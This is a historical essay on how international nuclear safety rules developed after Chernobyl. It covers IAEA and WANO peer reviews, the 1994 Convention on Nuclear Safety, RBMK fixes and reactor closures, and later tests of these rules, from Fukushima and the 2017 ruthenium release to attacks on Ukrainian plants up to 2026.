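Most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors after Chernobyl. The two treaties of September 1986 covered what a government must do after an accident, but did little to prevent another. Over the next fourteen years, governments and plant operators worked on prevention, mostly by inviting foreign specialists to review their plants for faults. In 1994 states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. A few countries also rebuilt or closed their most dangerous reactors, which cost far more than the reviews.

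### A team from Vienna

The IAEA created its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) in 1982. According to the IAEA's *OSART. Operational Safety Review Teams* (1995), the industry's safety work had until then focused mostly on design and construction, and attention moved to daily operation as more plants started up. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. The IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, a brochure with data to May 2022, lists only six countries that had received a team by the end of 1985. A team visited Soviet Ukraine in 1988, and by June 1994 teams had advised 56 plants in 27 countries.

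Under the procedure in the brochure, a mission takes about three years from the first letter to the last visit. A government writes to the IAEA 18 to 24 months before it wants the team to arrive. About a year before the mission, IAEA staff spend a few days at the plant to agree on what the review will cover, such as training, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency plans. The utility, the plant or the national regulator must promise to pay, though the IAEA's aid fund can cover missions that the agency's Board has approved. The plant then assesses itself and sends the team a package of documents at least a month before the mission.

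The team usually has two or three IAEA staff members and ten or more outside experts, and it may bring observers from plants that plan to host a mission. It stays for three weeks. After a day of training and a day of meetings and tours, the reviewers spend more than half of their time reading documents, interviewing staff and watching people work. They compare notes every day, keep the plant manager informed, and check each observation with a member of the plant's staff. If a practice falls short of the IAEA's safety standards, they make a recommendation. They can also suggest improvements, and they record good practices for other plants to copy.

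The plant and the regulator can comment on the report before it becomes final. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, only the agency, the utility and the regulator see the report for the first 90 days. After that the IAEA may release it, unless the host country objects. About 18 months after the mission, three to five reviewers return for a week to check what the plant has done about each point. These follow-up visits became standard in 1989.

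The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up visits made between 2012 and 2018 and found that plants had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, over 95 per cent of the findings. This is good evidence that hosts take the missions seriously, but the IAEA was assessing its own programme, counted unfinished repairs as successes, and could study only hosts that had let a team return. The share may have been lower in the 1990s, when many operators in eastern Europe were short of money. The agency says that a mission is not a regulatory inspection and does not try to judge a plant's overall safety.

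Countries also made very uneven use of the service, and a government with a badly run plant could avoid a review by not requesting one. By May 2022 France had hosted 34 missions, while the United States, with far more reactors, had hosted only nine. India told the 1994 treaty conference that its own regulator continually assessed its plants, and it did not host a team until 2012.

### Safety culture and the severity scale

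The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, tried to define what an organisation needs, beyond the right manuals, to be safe. It used the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and devoted a report to the idea in 1991. In an organisation with a good safety culture, managers and staff give safety problems the attention they deserve before they consider output or convenience. By this standard, the operators at Chernobyl should have abandoned the turbine test when the reactor's power fell too low, and their managers should have praised them for it. The designers who knew about the Ignalina measurements of 1983 should have warned every plant with the same control rods.

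INSAG's concept of safety culture moved some of the responsibility for accidents from the operators to the people who set their priorities. It was the closest the reviewers came to what Nye called complex learning, because INSAG was asking organisations to reorder their aims and put safety above production. But INSAG assumed that these organisations would keep running reactors. Attitudes are also harder to inspect than equipment, because a manager can learn to talk about safety culture while still rewarding whoever keeps the plant running.

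Governments also lacked a common way to tell the public how serious an event was. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The rating depends on how much radioactivity reached people and the environment, on the damage and contamination inside the plant, and on how many layers of protection failed. The last criterion allows a near miss to be rated even if no radioactivity escaped. Chernobyl is rated level 7 and Three Mile Island level 5.

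The country where an event happens chooses the rating, and the IAEA cannot overrule the rating. Participating countries have agreed to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, but the arrangement is voluntary, and no rating obliges a government to do anything further. The scale helps a government that wants to inform people, but one that wants to play down an event can start with a low rating and raise it later.

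### The operators' own club

A little over a year after Chernobyl, executives from 29 countries met in Paris and agreed that plant operators needed an international safety organisation. On 15 May 1989, nearly all of the world's 150 or so operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, the Los Angeles Times quoted Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generating board and WANO's first chairman, as saying, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us of the necessity".

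WANO first reviewed plants in 1992 and 1993, when it tried two reviews in each of its four regions, and it made the reviews a regular programme in about 1995. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), its chairman Zack Pate, a former head of INPO, the American operators' institute, said that WANO had hoped to review half of the world's plants by 2000 and had reviewed 62 per cent. The reviews were voluntary, and the reviewers came mainly from other operators. Pate gave the example of the team that reviewed Loviisa, a Finnish plant with Soviet-designed reactors. Nine members came from WANO's Moscow region, four or five from other European countries, two from the Atlanta region and one from the Tokyo region. They worked in Russian and wrote their final report in English.

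WANO's reviewers used performance objectives that closely matched INPO's. Their reports stayed within WANO, although a plant could show its report to the national regulator, and Pate thought many did. Members could ask for a grade, but only about a quarter of the countries did. WANO later introduced an assessment policy for all members with a power reactor (WANO, 2015). A bad report had no formal consequences. WANO sometimes arranged practical help for a struggling member, but Pate admitted it did little of this.

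Operators relied on one another because an accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. WANO's own history describes the lesson of 1986 as "an event at one plant impacted every plant". A plant manager who believes this has reason to help competitors and accept their criticism. The manager will also speak more freely if the reviewers' notes cannot end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Pate thought that perhaps half the benefit of a review came from the plant's preparations for it, and that visiting reviewers also took good ideas home. Publishing the review would add little to either benefit, and fear of publication might discourage a plant from inviting a team.

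WANO's figures on plant performance provide some support for this case. Members reported data such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses to a central database, where each could compare itself with the rest. WANO combined the measures into an index, on which the worst-performing quarter of reactors rose from 42.5 points in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. Foreign regulators had recently told the American commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, that they suspected plants could manipulate such numbers. Pate replied that WANO had found errors but no deliberate misreporting. Even if the numbers are accurate, WANO cannot take credit for all of the improvement. Some of the worst reactors closed during these years, new ones opened, and the index measures reliable production as well as safety.

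Confidentiality, however, prevents people living near a plant, at home or across a border, from learning whether reviewers have found a dangerous fault or whether the operator has corrected it. The need for candour justifies keeping interviews private, but it is a weaker reason for hiding whether a plant has made an urgent repair. Some publication seems compatible with peer review, since many hosts of IAEA missions post the reports online and still invite teams. Those hosts may have the least to hide, though, and they may tell an IAEA team less than they would tell fellow operators.

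INPO also had a strong regulator behind it, which WANO lacked in many countries. An American plant that ignored INPO still had to deal with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut it down. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan recalled INPO's advice that if it and the regulator disagreed about a plant, one should "believe the worst". McGaffigan also said that a letter from INPO to the board of Commonwealth Edison, a large Illinois utility, had a profound effect after the regulator's own warnings had failed. But Pate said that regulators in some countries had too little independence or authority. If an operator there ignored a WANO team's criticism, nobody else was likely to force it to act.

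Early in Pate's chairmanship, which began in 1997, WANO broke its own confidentiality rule after a review team found what he called "really troublesome situations" at Chernobyl's unit 3. WANO's governing board asked the operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report, and it informed the G7's safety representatives. US Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, to encourage improvements. WANO could pass on the warning, but only governments with money and influence could put pressure on Ukraine. Unit 3 kept running until the end of 2000.

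WANO's reviews also took "only a minimal look" at whether a plant's design was sound, Pate told the commission. Most IAEA missions likewise concentrated on operation, although the agency also reviewed the design of some plants in Bulgaria, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine. A typical peer review of Chernobyl in 1985 might have criticised the station's discipline and procedures without examining the tips of its control rods.

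### Why the treaty has principles instead of standards

Many ageing Soviet-designed reactors remained in eastern Europe after communism fell, and the journal note *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* places the 1994 treaty in this context.

Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention at an IAEA conference in September 1991. Experts from about 50 countries met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 under Zygmund Domaratzki, a Canadian. Delegates from 83 states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in Vienna on 17 June 1994.

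The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should contain binding technical standards. The records in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) show that Austria, which had no nuclear power, wanted mandatory minimum standards based on the IAEA's codes. It also wanted the agency to have a regulatory role like its existing one of checking that nuclear material did not go into weapons. Nigeria asked that specific safety standards follow soon. The United States replied that detailed rules would intrude on each government's responsibility for regulating its own industry. Brazil's delegate wanted the parties to promote safety "through education without mandatory or punitive measures", and India argued that countries could reach the same level of safety by different technical means.

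Supporters of binding standards had effectively lost by October 1992. Jankowitsch and Flakus report in *International convention on nuclear safety* that the IAEA's advisers already favoured general principles over technical details in December 1991. The following October, the experts agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character", relying on reports and pressure from other parties, with no inspections or penalties. Austria accepted the result as the best available compromise, and Switzerland preferred an imperfect treaty to none.

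Money was one reason for this choice. Ukraine told the conference that it intended to improve its plants but could not pay for the work until its economy had stabilised. Iran warned that some states might have to close their plants without foreign help. Strict standards would therefore have demanded most from the countries with the least money, and these countries could have stayed out. The drafters wanted them to join because their reactors worried everybody else. As a result, well-regulated countries could join the treaty without changing much. Finland had compared its rules with the draft principles in 1992 and found that it already complied with all of them.

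The convention thus had almost no depth for Finland by the measure of Downs and colleagues. Blix told the conference that the practical difference between well-developed recommendations and a binding convention was "perhaps not very great", although he thought states felt more strongly committed to a convention. The convention could require more of a country whose regulator was weak or answered to the ministry that built the reactors, because each party has to give its regulator adequate authority, money and staff, and separate it effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

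The convention applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land. It excludes research reactors, separate fuel factories, submarines and military reactors, many of which the Notification Convention of 1986 does cover. The United States argued that civil power plants posed the greatest risk because of the amount of radioactive material and energy inside them. India, Egypt and Iran wanted military facilities included. Finland and Sweden promised to apply its principles voluntarily to other civil uses of nuclear energy. The parties promised in the preamble to begin work on a radioactive waste treaty, which states adopted in 1997.

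Some of the Convention's obligations address what went wrong in 1986. Article 19 requires operators to report significant incidents to their regulator, and parties must ensure that operators use existing channels to share important experience with other operators and international bodies. But each country decides what is important enough to share. Article 10 requires "due priority" for safety, a weaker standard than the overriding priority that INSAG had in mind.

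Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety comes closest to restricting the operation of unsafe plants. Each party must review the safety of its existing plants and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to the necessary level, it "should" plan to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible. In setting the date, it may consider its energy supply and the social, environmental and economic effects. Turkey's delegate objected that an unsafe plant should close immediately, whatever the economic cost. Under the adopted text, a government that depends on a dangerous reactor can keep it running for years and still argue that it is complying.

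Armenia shows why governments wanted this freedom. It had closed its only nuclear plant after an earthquake and later restarted one of the two reactors. Pate visited and learned that the country had brownouts whenever this reactor stopped. He had worried that the staff would feel pressure to keep it running regardless of safety, but he came away convinced that their pride and sense of purpose had made it safer. He may have been right about the staff, but their dedication could not change the reactor's design or the risk of another earthquake. The visit also shows how easily a sympathetic colleague can give a plant the benefit of the doubt.

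### Reports, questions and a closed meeting

The convention took effect on 24 October 1996 and has 98 parties, according to the OECD-NEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Each party must report at least every three years on how it has carried out every obligation. Under guidance that the 1994 conference attached to its final act, a party that has failed to meet an obligation should say so and explain what it plans to do. The other parties study the report and send written questions, which the country answers. Officials and experts then discuss the reports at review meetings in Vienna, the first of which took place in April 1999.

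Parties to the Convention are legally required to attend its review meetings and let other parties discuss their reports, whereas IAEA missions and WANO reviews take place only by invitation. The questioners are themselves regulators, who know where a report is likely to be vague. The United States, which has the most reactors, must also answer them. Richard Meserve, then chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was surprised by how closely other regulators questioned him about American performance indicators at the 2002 meeting.

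Countries reviewing another country's safety report must rely on the report alone, because the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives them no right to visit a plant. Austria had wanted independent experts to examine the reports first and the parties to make recommendations afterwards. Other countries worried about the expense. Israel suggested limiting the collective review to a single hearing, while India wanted detailed international review only for plants whose accidents could seriously affect other countries. India's proposal had some merit because it would have directed attention to the most dangerous reactors, but someone would have had to decide which reactors those were.

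The parties' discussions at review meetings are confidential under Article 27. They publish a summary, but they must adopt it by consensus, so a country can block a sentence that embarrasses it. Many governments publish their own reports, though the convention does not require this. If a country's answers are poor, the others can raise the matter again three years later, but they cannot fine it or close its plant. If parties disagree about what the text means, the convention provides only for consultation. An amendment agreed at a meeting takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and an attempt to strengthen the convention failed in 2015.

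### Rebuilding the RBMK

The Soviet government began to modify its remaining RBMK reactors in 1986, years before anyone proposed the convention. Its engineers had to weaken the void effect, in which boiling water speeds up the reaction, and make the emergency shutdown safe and fast. They added 80 to 90 permanent neutron absorbers to each core. Water then accounted for a smaller share of the absorption, so losing it made less difference. Because the absorbers also weakened the reaction in normal operation, the engineers compensated by raising the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 2 to 2.4 per cent. These changes, together with a rule that operators keep the equivalent of at least 43 control rods in the core, cut the void effect to about a sixth of its former strength.

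The engineers also redesigned the control rods to remove the column of water that had made lowering them dangerous. They cut the full insertion time from about 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate system that could drive 24 rods into the core in about two and a half seconds. Operators had to pay for new equipment, more expensive fuel and the electricity lost while the reactors were out of service.

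These modifications to the RBMK reactors probably did more to prevent a second Chernobyl than any review of the period, because they corrected the reactors themselves. The Soviet leadership could order them without a treaty. It made them to keep the reactors running, so they do not show that it valued restraint more. The RBMKs still had no containment building.

### Who paid for closures

After 1991 the countries that had inherited Soviet-designed reactors could not afford all the repairs, and Western governments began to contribute. The G7 agreed on an assistance programme in Munich in 1992. In 1993 donors set up a Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which Western governments had helped to found to support the former communist countries. The donors attached conditions to some of the money. For example, Lithuania agreed in 1994 not to extend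 the life of the reactors at Ignalina by replacing their fuel channels, in return for a grant to improve the plant.

The prospect of joining the European Union gave Western governments more influence. In 1999 three candidates for membership, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, committed to closing their oldest Soviet-designed reactors early. The EU had no detailed reactor safety rules of its own to apply, but it could delay or refuse membership, which mattered far more to these governments than criticism at a review meeting. It also offered money towards the cost of closure.

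Other countries closed reactors for domestic reasons. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and their last plants had stopped by 1990. Italy had wanted nuclear power before the accident, so this was a much clearer change of aims than anything in the convention. In 1990, as Germany reunified, the authorities in the east shut down the Soviet-designed reactors at Greifswald because bringing them up to West German requirements would have been too expensive.

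Ukraine took longer to close Chernobyl. The station's three surviving reactors had returned to service by the end of 1987. In October 1991 a fire in the turbine hall permanently shut down unit 2, and parliament resolved to close the other two by the end of 1993. Then the economy collapsed, and Russia began to charge much more for oil and gas. Ukrainians knew the plant was dangerous, but they needed its electricity and jobs. In October 1993 parliament voted to keep the station running and lifted its ban on new reactors.

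In December 1995 Ukraine signed a memorandum in Ottawa with the G7 and the European Commission to close the station by 2000. The supporting programme came to about $2.3 billion, mostly in loans. Unit 1 stopped in November 1996. The convention had taken effect only a month earlier, almost a year after the memorandum was signed, so it can hardly explain the agreement. At most, the negotiations over Article 6 may have strengthened the general view that countries should close plants they could not make safe. WANO's warning about unit 3 probably had a more direct effect, because it gave the G7 governments new evidence to use in their talks with Kyiv.

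Ukraine also wanted help to finish two partly built reactors, at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne, to replace the lost electricity. This divided the donors, some of whom did not want to pay for new nuclear plants as a condition of closing an old one. On 7 December 2000 the EBRD approved a loan of $215 million for the two reactors. Eight days later Kuchma ordered the shutdown of unit 3. Ukraine later rejected the loan's terms and finished both reactors in 2004, largely with its own money.

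## How the rules held up, 1993 to 2026

For ten years after Chernobyl's last working reactor closed, no severe accident at a power plant tested the rules that governments had agreed since 1986. The first test came in Japan, a rich democracy that had joined both 1986 treaties and the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Later tests came in Russia and occupied Ukraine.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. Three reactors melted down, and according to The Japan Times (2015) more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns.

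The Notification Convention required Japan to warn other countries only if the release could matter to their safety. Japan might have argued that the release could not, since the nearest foreign territory was hundreds of kilometres away and much of it blew out to sea, but Japan did not delay on those grounds. Liberatore writes in *Learning from Chornobyl* that the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency and ordered evacuations on the day of the earthquake, and that the IAEA's emergency centre knew of the accident the same day. Liberatore credits the lessons of Chernobyl with this speed and with the quick arrival of foreign help. American forces, for example, did relief work in Japan from 12 March to 4 May. But much of that help would probably have come for the earthquake and tsunami even without a reactor accident.

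Japan's information was more uneven. The regulator first rated the accident at level 4 on the international scale, raised it to 5 a week later and did not raise it to 7, Chernobyl's level, until 12 April. The plant's owner, Tepco, did not confirm the meltdowns until May. A government computer system had forecast where the wind would carry the release, but officials did not publish the forecasts until 23 March. By then, some families had fled north-west, under the plume. These failures mostly harmed people in Japan, and the convention protects only other states. It also does not require a government to report more than it knows, so a low first rating would be hard to call a breach.

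The Fukushima accident was more damaging to the reputation of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which is supposed to prevent accidents. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, quotes Japan's 2010 national report, which claimed that the country "has ensured implementation" of the treaty. In his view, Japan was falling short of at least two articles, on the regulator's independence and the siting of plants. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This was no secret, unlike the fault in the RBMK's control rods, which Soviet designers had hidden. Other parties could question Japan about it at four review meetings, but they could not make it reorganise its ministries. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012, after the accident.

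Some countries went further and gave up nuclear power. Hinderstein (2026) points out in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* that public support fell sharply in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium after 1986, but phase-outs took hold there only after Fukushima. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Giving up nuclear power was a change of aims in Nye's sense, but each country made the change alone and could reverse it the same way, as Belgium did when it repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

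### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

Right after the 2011 Fukushima accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory, and the agency put forward similar ideas, according to Hibbs. China, India and the United States rejected them as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In September 2011 the IAEA's members instead endorsed a nonbinding Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which covered 12 areas, including emergency preparedness and national regulators.

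The plan had some effect. Governments had their plants reassessed for earthquakes, floods and long losses of power, and in Europe experts from different countries checked one another's results. By 2015 nearly all the convention's parties that had nuclear power plants had completed such a reassessment or promised one, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Many operators then bought equipment they had lacked, such as mobile pumps and generators. Most governments and operators had a strong interest in these measures, because another meltdown might have turned their own voters or customers against them.

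Switzerland still wanted a legal duty, and in December 2013 it proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18 of the convention. The paragraph would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one occurred, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The dispute was over the next sentence, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants".

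The United States and other countries with older reactors argued that the Swiss text would force them to close plants. Some modern safety features cost too much to add to an old reactor, and others do not fit. Engineers can hardly build a core catcher, for instance, which is a structure that holds molten fuel, beneath a plant that is already running. The Swiss text asked only for "appropriate" improvements, which might have left room for such cases, but the American government had no guarantee that others would read it that way.

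Hibbs traces the split between Europe and the United States to how each paid for safety. European governments had made owners upgrade their plants continually, at a time when regulated monopolies could pass the cost on to customers. American plants sold power in competitive markets, and their regulator had relied on fewer, cheaper changes that it considered effective. Reactor vendors also feared wording that would favour their competitors, because their designs handled molten fuel differently. The French and Russian designs had core catchers, while the American AP1000 was meant to keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel.

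Diplomats told Reuters that Russia also opposed the amendment (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Russia had changed sides since 2011, perhaps because it still ran eleven RBMKs without containment buildings. Opponents also warned that the amendment would stall in national parliaments. This was a reasonable concern, since an amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft, adopted in 2005, had not entered into force ten years later.

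In April 2014, two thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now the head of the IAEA, prepared the conference and decided that it should act by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. Grossi defended the choice by warning against a "two tiered, two speed" regime, in which some parties would follow stricter rules than others. When 77 parties could not agree on the amendment, he offered them a declaration, and the conference adopted it in a single day, on 9 February 2015.

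The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety contains three principles. The first is that new plants should be designed and sited to avoid early releases and any release large enough to require long-term protective measures. This is at least as demanding as the Swiss wording. The second is that owners of existing plants should assess them regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. The third is that national rules should take the IAEA's standards into account. The second principle repeats much of what Article 6 of the convention already required, so the countries that had resisted the amendment conceded very little on existing plants, the ones that worried Switzerland. But the parties promised to report on all three principles and question one another about them.

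Hans Wanner, the director of the Swiss regulator ENSI, gave two different judgments of the result. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* quoted him as calling it a success for safety worldwide. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quoted him as saying that, without the support of the major nuclear countries, "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved". France's regulator was closer to the second view and said that the declaration did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations. The European Union had by then made a similar objective legally binding on its members, so the two-speed regime that Grossi feared already existed.

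### Ruthenium over Europe

Japan's accident was impossible to hide, but no government has admitted to causing the release of radioactive material that spread across most of Europe in the autumn of 2017.

In early October 2017, laboratories in Italy and then in most other European countries found ruthenium-106 on their air filters. This substance forms when uranium splits, has a half-life of about a year, and is not normally present in the air. IRSN (2018), the French radiation protection institute, counted detections in 31 countries. The amounts were harmless. Someone who breathed the highest concentration reported in Europe, measured in Bucharest, for three days would have received less than a thousandth of the recommended annual limit for the public. But the release must have been large to remain measurable so far away. IRSN estimated it at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is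 a trillion becquerels).

Scientists could quickly rule out several explanations. A damaged reactor would have released iodine, caesium and many other radioactive substances along with ruthenium. Some satellites carry a radioactive power source, but the IAEA found that none containing ruthenium had fallen to earth. The remaining possibility was a release from a plant that handles used fuel or makes radioactive sources.

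To find the place, IRSN laid a grid over a map from the Atlantic to western Siberia and treated each of 720 points as a possible source. For each point its staff used a weather model to calculate how much ruthenium every monitoring station would have recorded if the source had released one unit on a given day. They then looked for the daily releases that best matched 368 real measurements, by making this quantity as small as possible:

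J(σ) = ‖μ − Hσ‖² + λ²‖σ‖²

Here μ is the list of measurements, σ the unknown releases, and H the table of calculated effects, so Hσ is what the stations should have recorded. The first term measures the mismatch between μ and Hσ. The second penalises very large releases, which could otherwise result from fitting small errors in the data, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. IRSN found that the choice of λ made little difference.

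Simulated releases matched the measurements well only when the source was between the Volga and the Urals. For sources there, over 40 per cent of the simulated concentrations were within a factor of two of the measured ones. The share fell to about 30 per cent for sources at the border between Russia and Ukraine and below 20 per cent towards western Europe. Weather models are rough over thousands of kilometres, so the difference between locations matters more than the 40 per cent figure itself. German specialists, using their own data and models, also pointed to the southern Urals.

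Russian measurements agreed. The national weather service, Roshydromet, had found ruthenium on the ground at Kyshtym on 23 September, days before anyone detected it in western Europe. The deposit at Metlino reached about 340 becquerels per square metre on 26 September, compared with 78 in Kraków a week later. Kyshtym and Metlino are near Mayak, a large complex where Russia reprocesses used nuclear fuel, dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium. A waste tank exploded there in 1957, and the Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident for over thirty years.

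Stations in Austria, the Czech Republic and Sweden also detected a rarer form of the element, ruthenium-103, at about one part in 4,000. Its half-life is only 39 days, so its share shrinks as fuel ages. From this, Masson, Zok and colleagues, in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, calculated that the fuel had left its reactor no more than two years before it was reprocessed. They suggested that Mayak might have used such fresh fuel to make an intense source of cerium-144 for a neutrino experiment in Italy. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined the stable forms of ruthenium on the filters and found them consistent with civilian nuclear activities.

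The IAEA asked its members for data, and 36 countries sent measurements. All of them, and nine more without monitoring equipment, said nothing had happened on their territory. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's list contained two readings from Russia, one of zero and one minimal, although Roshydromet had already recorded ruthenium near Mayak at hundreds of times the previous month's level. Roshydromet later said it had put its data on its website on 13 October. The agency concluded that it could not say where the ruthenium came from "without factual reporting from a State".

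Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, denied that any of its plants was the source. It argued in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* that a release of this size would have set off alarms at Mayak and exposed the staff, yet an independent laboratory had tested 250 employees and found nothing. It added that the cerium project had involved only material with barely detectable ruthenium. A Russian institute had set up a commission with experts from six European countries, which met in Moscow in January and April 2018. *International Commission reviews release of ruthenium-106*, by the German radiation protection office (BfS), reports that the members agreed on a release of about 100 terabecquerels and on the need for more measurements, beginning in the Chelyabinsk region, where Mayak lies, but did not agree on the source. Measurements on site could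 have supported Rosatom's denial if it was true. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group writes in *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* that it asked about taking them and received no positive answer.

Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the Notification Convention. Reprocessing plants are on the treaty's list and the ruthenium crossed borders, but the release also had to be one that "could be" significant for safety in another country. The levels measured in Europe were too low for that. Nobody at the plant could have been sure of this on the first day, but the treaty contains no presumption in favour of notifying. The Convention on Nuclear Safety did not apply because it covers only power plants. Russia had also inherited the Soviet opt-out from the court procedure. ENSREG publicly regretted the lack of a joint conclusion, and no penalty followed.

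The episode went better than April 1986 in one respect, because Europeans did not need Moscow to tell them that a release had happened or that their air was safe. A dense network of laboratories shared its results within days and traced the release to a region within weeks, although Moscow could still withhold the cause.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa missile range on the White Sea killed five Rosatom employees and, reportedly, two military personnel. Two days later Rosatom said the accident had involved "isotopic sources of fuel on a liquid propulsion unit". Outside analysts suspected the Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine that President Putin had announced the year before. In October an American official, Thomas DiNanno, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while the Russians were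 recovering a missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test. Bugos (2019) notes in *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* that Russia's representative addressed the same committee the next day and did not mention the accident.

When the IAEA contacted Russia, the emergencies ministry replied that the Notification Convention did not apply because the site was not a facility "for the peaceful use of nuclear energy" (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). This was a poor reading of the treaty, which covers military reactors as well as civil ones. If the Americans were right that a nuclear reaction had occurred, the treaty arguably covered the engine. If the device was a simpler power source that ran on the heat of radioactive decay, the treaty probably did not apply, since it mentions such sources only in space.

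Russia had a better argument that it did not use, which was that the accident lacked significance for any other country. This was probably true, since DiNanno himself said that the radioactive cloud "was not dangerous per se". That left only the voluntary 1986 pledge, which covers weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour, and Russia could say that this one did not. The American complaint was therefore about concealment, which neither the treaty nor the pledge prohibits when an accident endangers only the country where it happens.

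Other countries had a second source of information, the stations that monitor for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russia hosts seven that measure radioactive particles. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reports that two of these stopped sending data on 10 August and two more on 13 August. Russian officials blamed network problems. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also said that sending the data was voluntary, and legally he was right, since the treaty has never entered into force. Two stations had resumed by 20 August. The timing suggests that somebody switched the stations off to keep foreigners from identifying what had burned, although nobody has proved it.

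The accident did not make Russia give up the missile. In October 2025 it announced a successful long-distance flight.

### Power stations in a war

The treaties written after Chernobyl assume that the government responsible for a plant also controls it. On 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian troops took Chernobyl. Hinderstein describes this as the first time an invading force had occupied a nuclear facility. The troops dug trenches in contaminated soil, and around 300 workers and guards could not leave and had to work extremely long shifts. Most of the troops had withdrawn by the end of March. In early March the Russians also seized Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, which they still hold.

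A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, prohibits most attacks on nuclear power stations if the attacks could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity. The nuclear safety treaties do not cover such attacks. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires Ukraine to ensure that an independent regulator supervises Zaporizhzhia, but the regulator's inspectors cannot get into the Russian-held plant. If there were an accident, Ukraine would have to warn other countries, even though Russia is the one reading the plant's instruments.

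The IAEA had no procedure for protecting nuclear plants in wartime, so it improvised. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, drew up "seven indispensable pillars" of safety, including intact buildings, staff who can work free of undue pressure, and power from outside the site. In September 2022 he led a team across the front line to the Zaporizhzhia plant, and the agency has kept people there ever since. They walk around the site, ask to see equipment and report what they find.

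Events in the spring of 2026 show the limits of what IAEA teams can achieve. In late April a drone killed a worker at the Zaporizhzhia complex, and on 3 May another hit the plant's radiation control laboratory outside the site. *U.S. and G-7 Commit to Secure Chernobyl* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the IAEA team visited the laboratory the next day and found damage to the instruments that would measure the weather in an emergency. The Notification Convention requires states to report such readings. Grossi called on both sides to avoid military activity near any nuclear site, but did not say who had sent the drone. The team gives other governments a neutral witness, which Sweden lacked in 1986, but it cannot stop attacks. Liberatore writes that all seven pillars have been partly or wholly compromised.

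On 14 February 2025 a drone also struck Chernobyl, setting fire to the outer cladding of the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that engineers had slid over the ruins of reactor 4 in 2016. The arch cost $2.6 billion by Hinderstein's figure and was meant to last a hundred years. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No radioactivity escaped.

The full damage became clear only later. Ukraine's regulator asked the IAEA for a thorough assessment, and a team visited in November. Davenport (2026), in *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl*, reports the team's conclusion that the arch had "lost its primary safety functions", above all its ability to confine radioactive material. The load-bearing structure and the monitoring systems had no permanent damage, so the arch can be saved, but damp air now gets in, and corrosion will ruin it unless somebody repairs it.

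The G7 put the cost of repairing the arch at $500 million. On 29 April 2026, three days after the fortieth anniversary of the accident, the United States promised up to $100 million and asked its partners to share the rest. The European Union spent $43 million on nuclear safety in Ukraine in 2025, part of it on the arch. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development estimates that the work could cost €500 million or more and should be finished by 2030. These contributions are voluntary, since the Assistance Convention gives Ukraine only the right to ask for help.

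### The review meeting of April 2026

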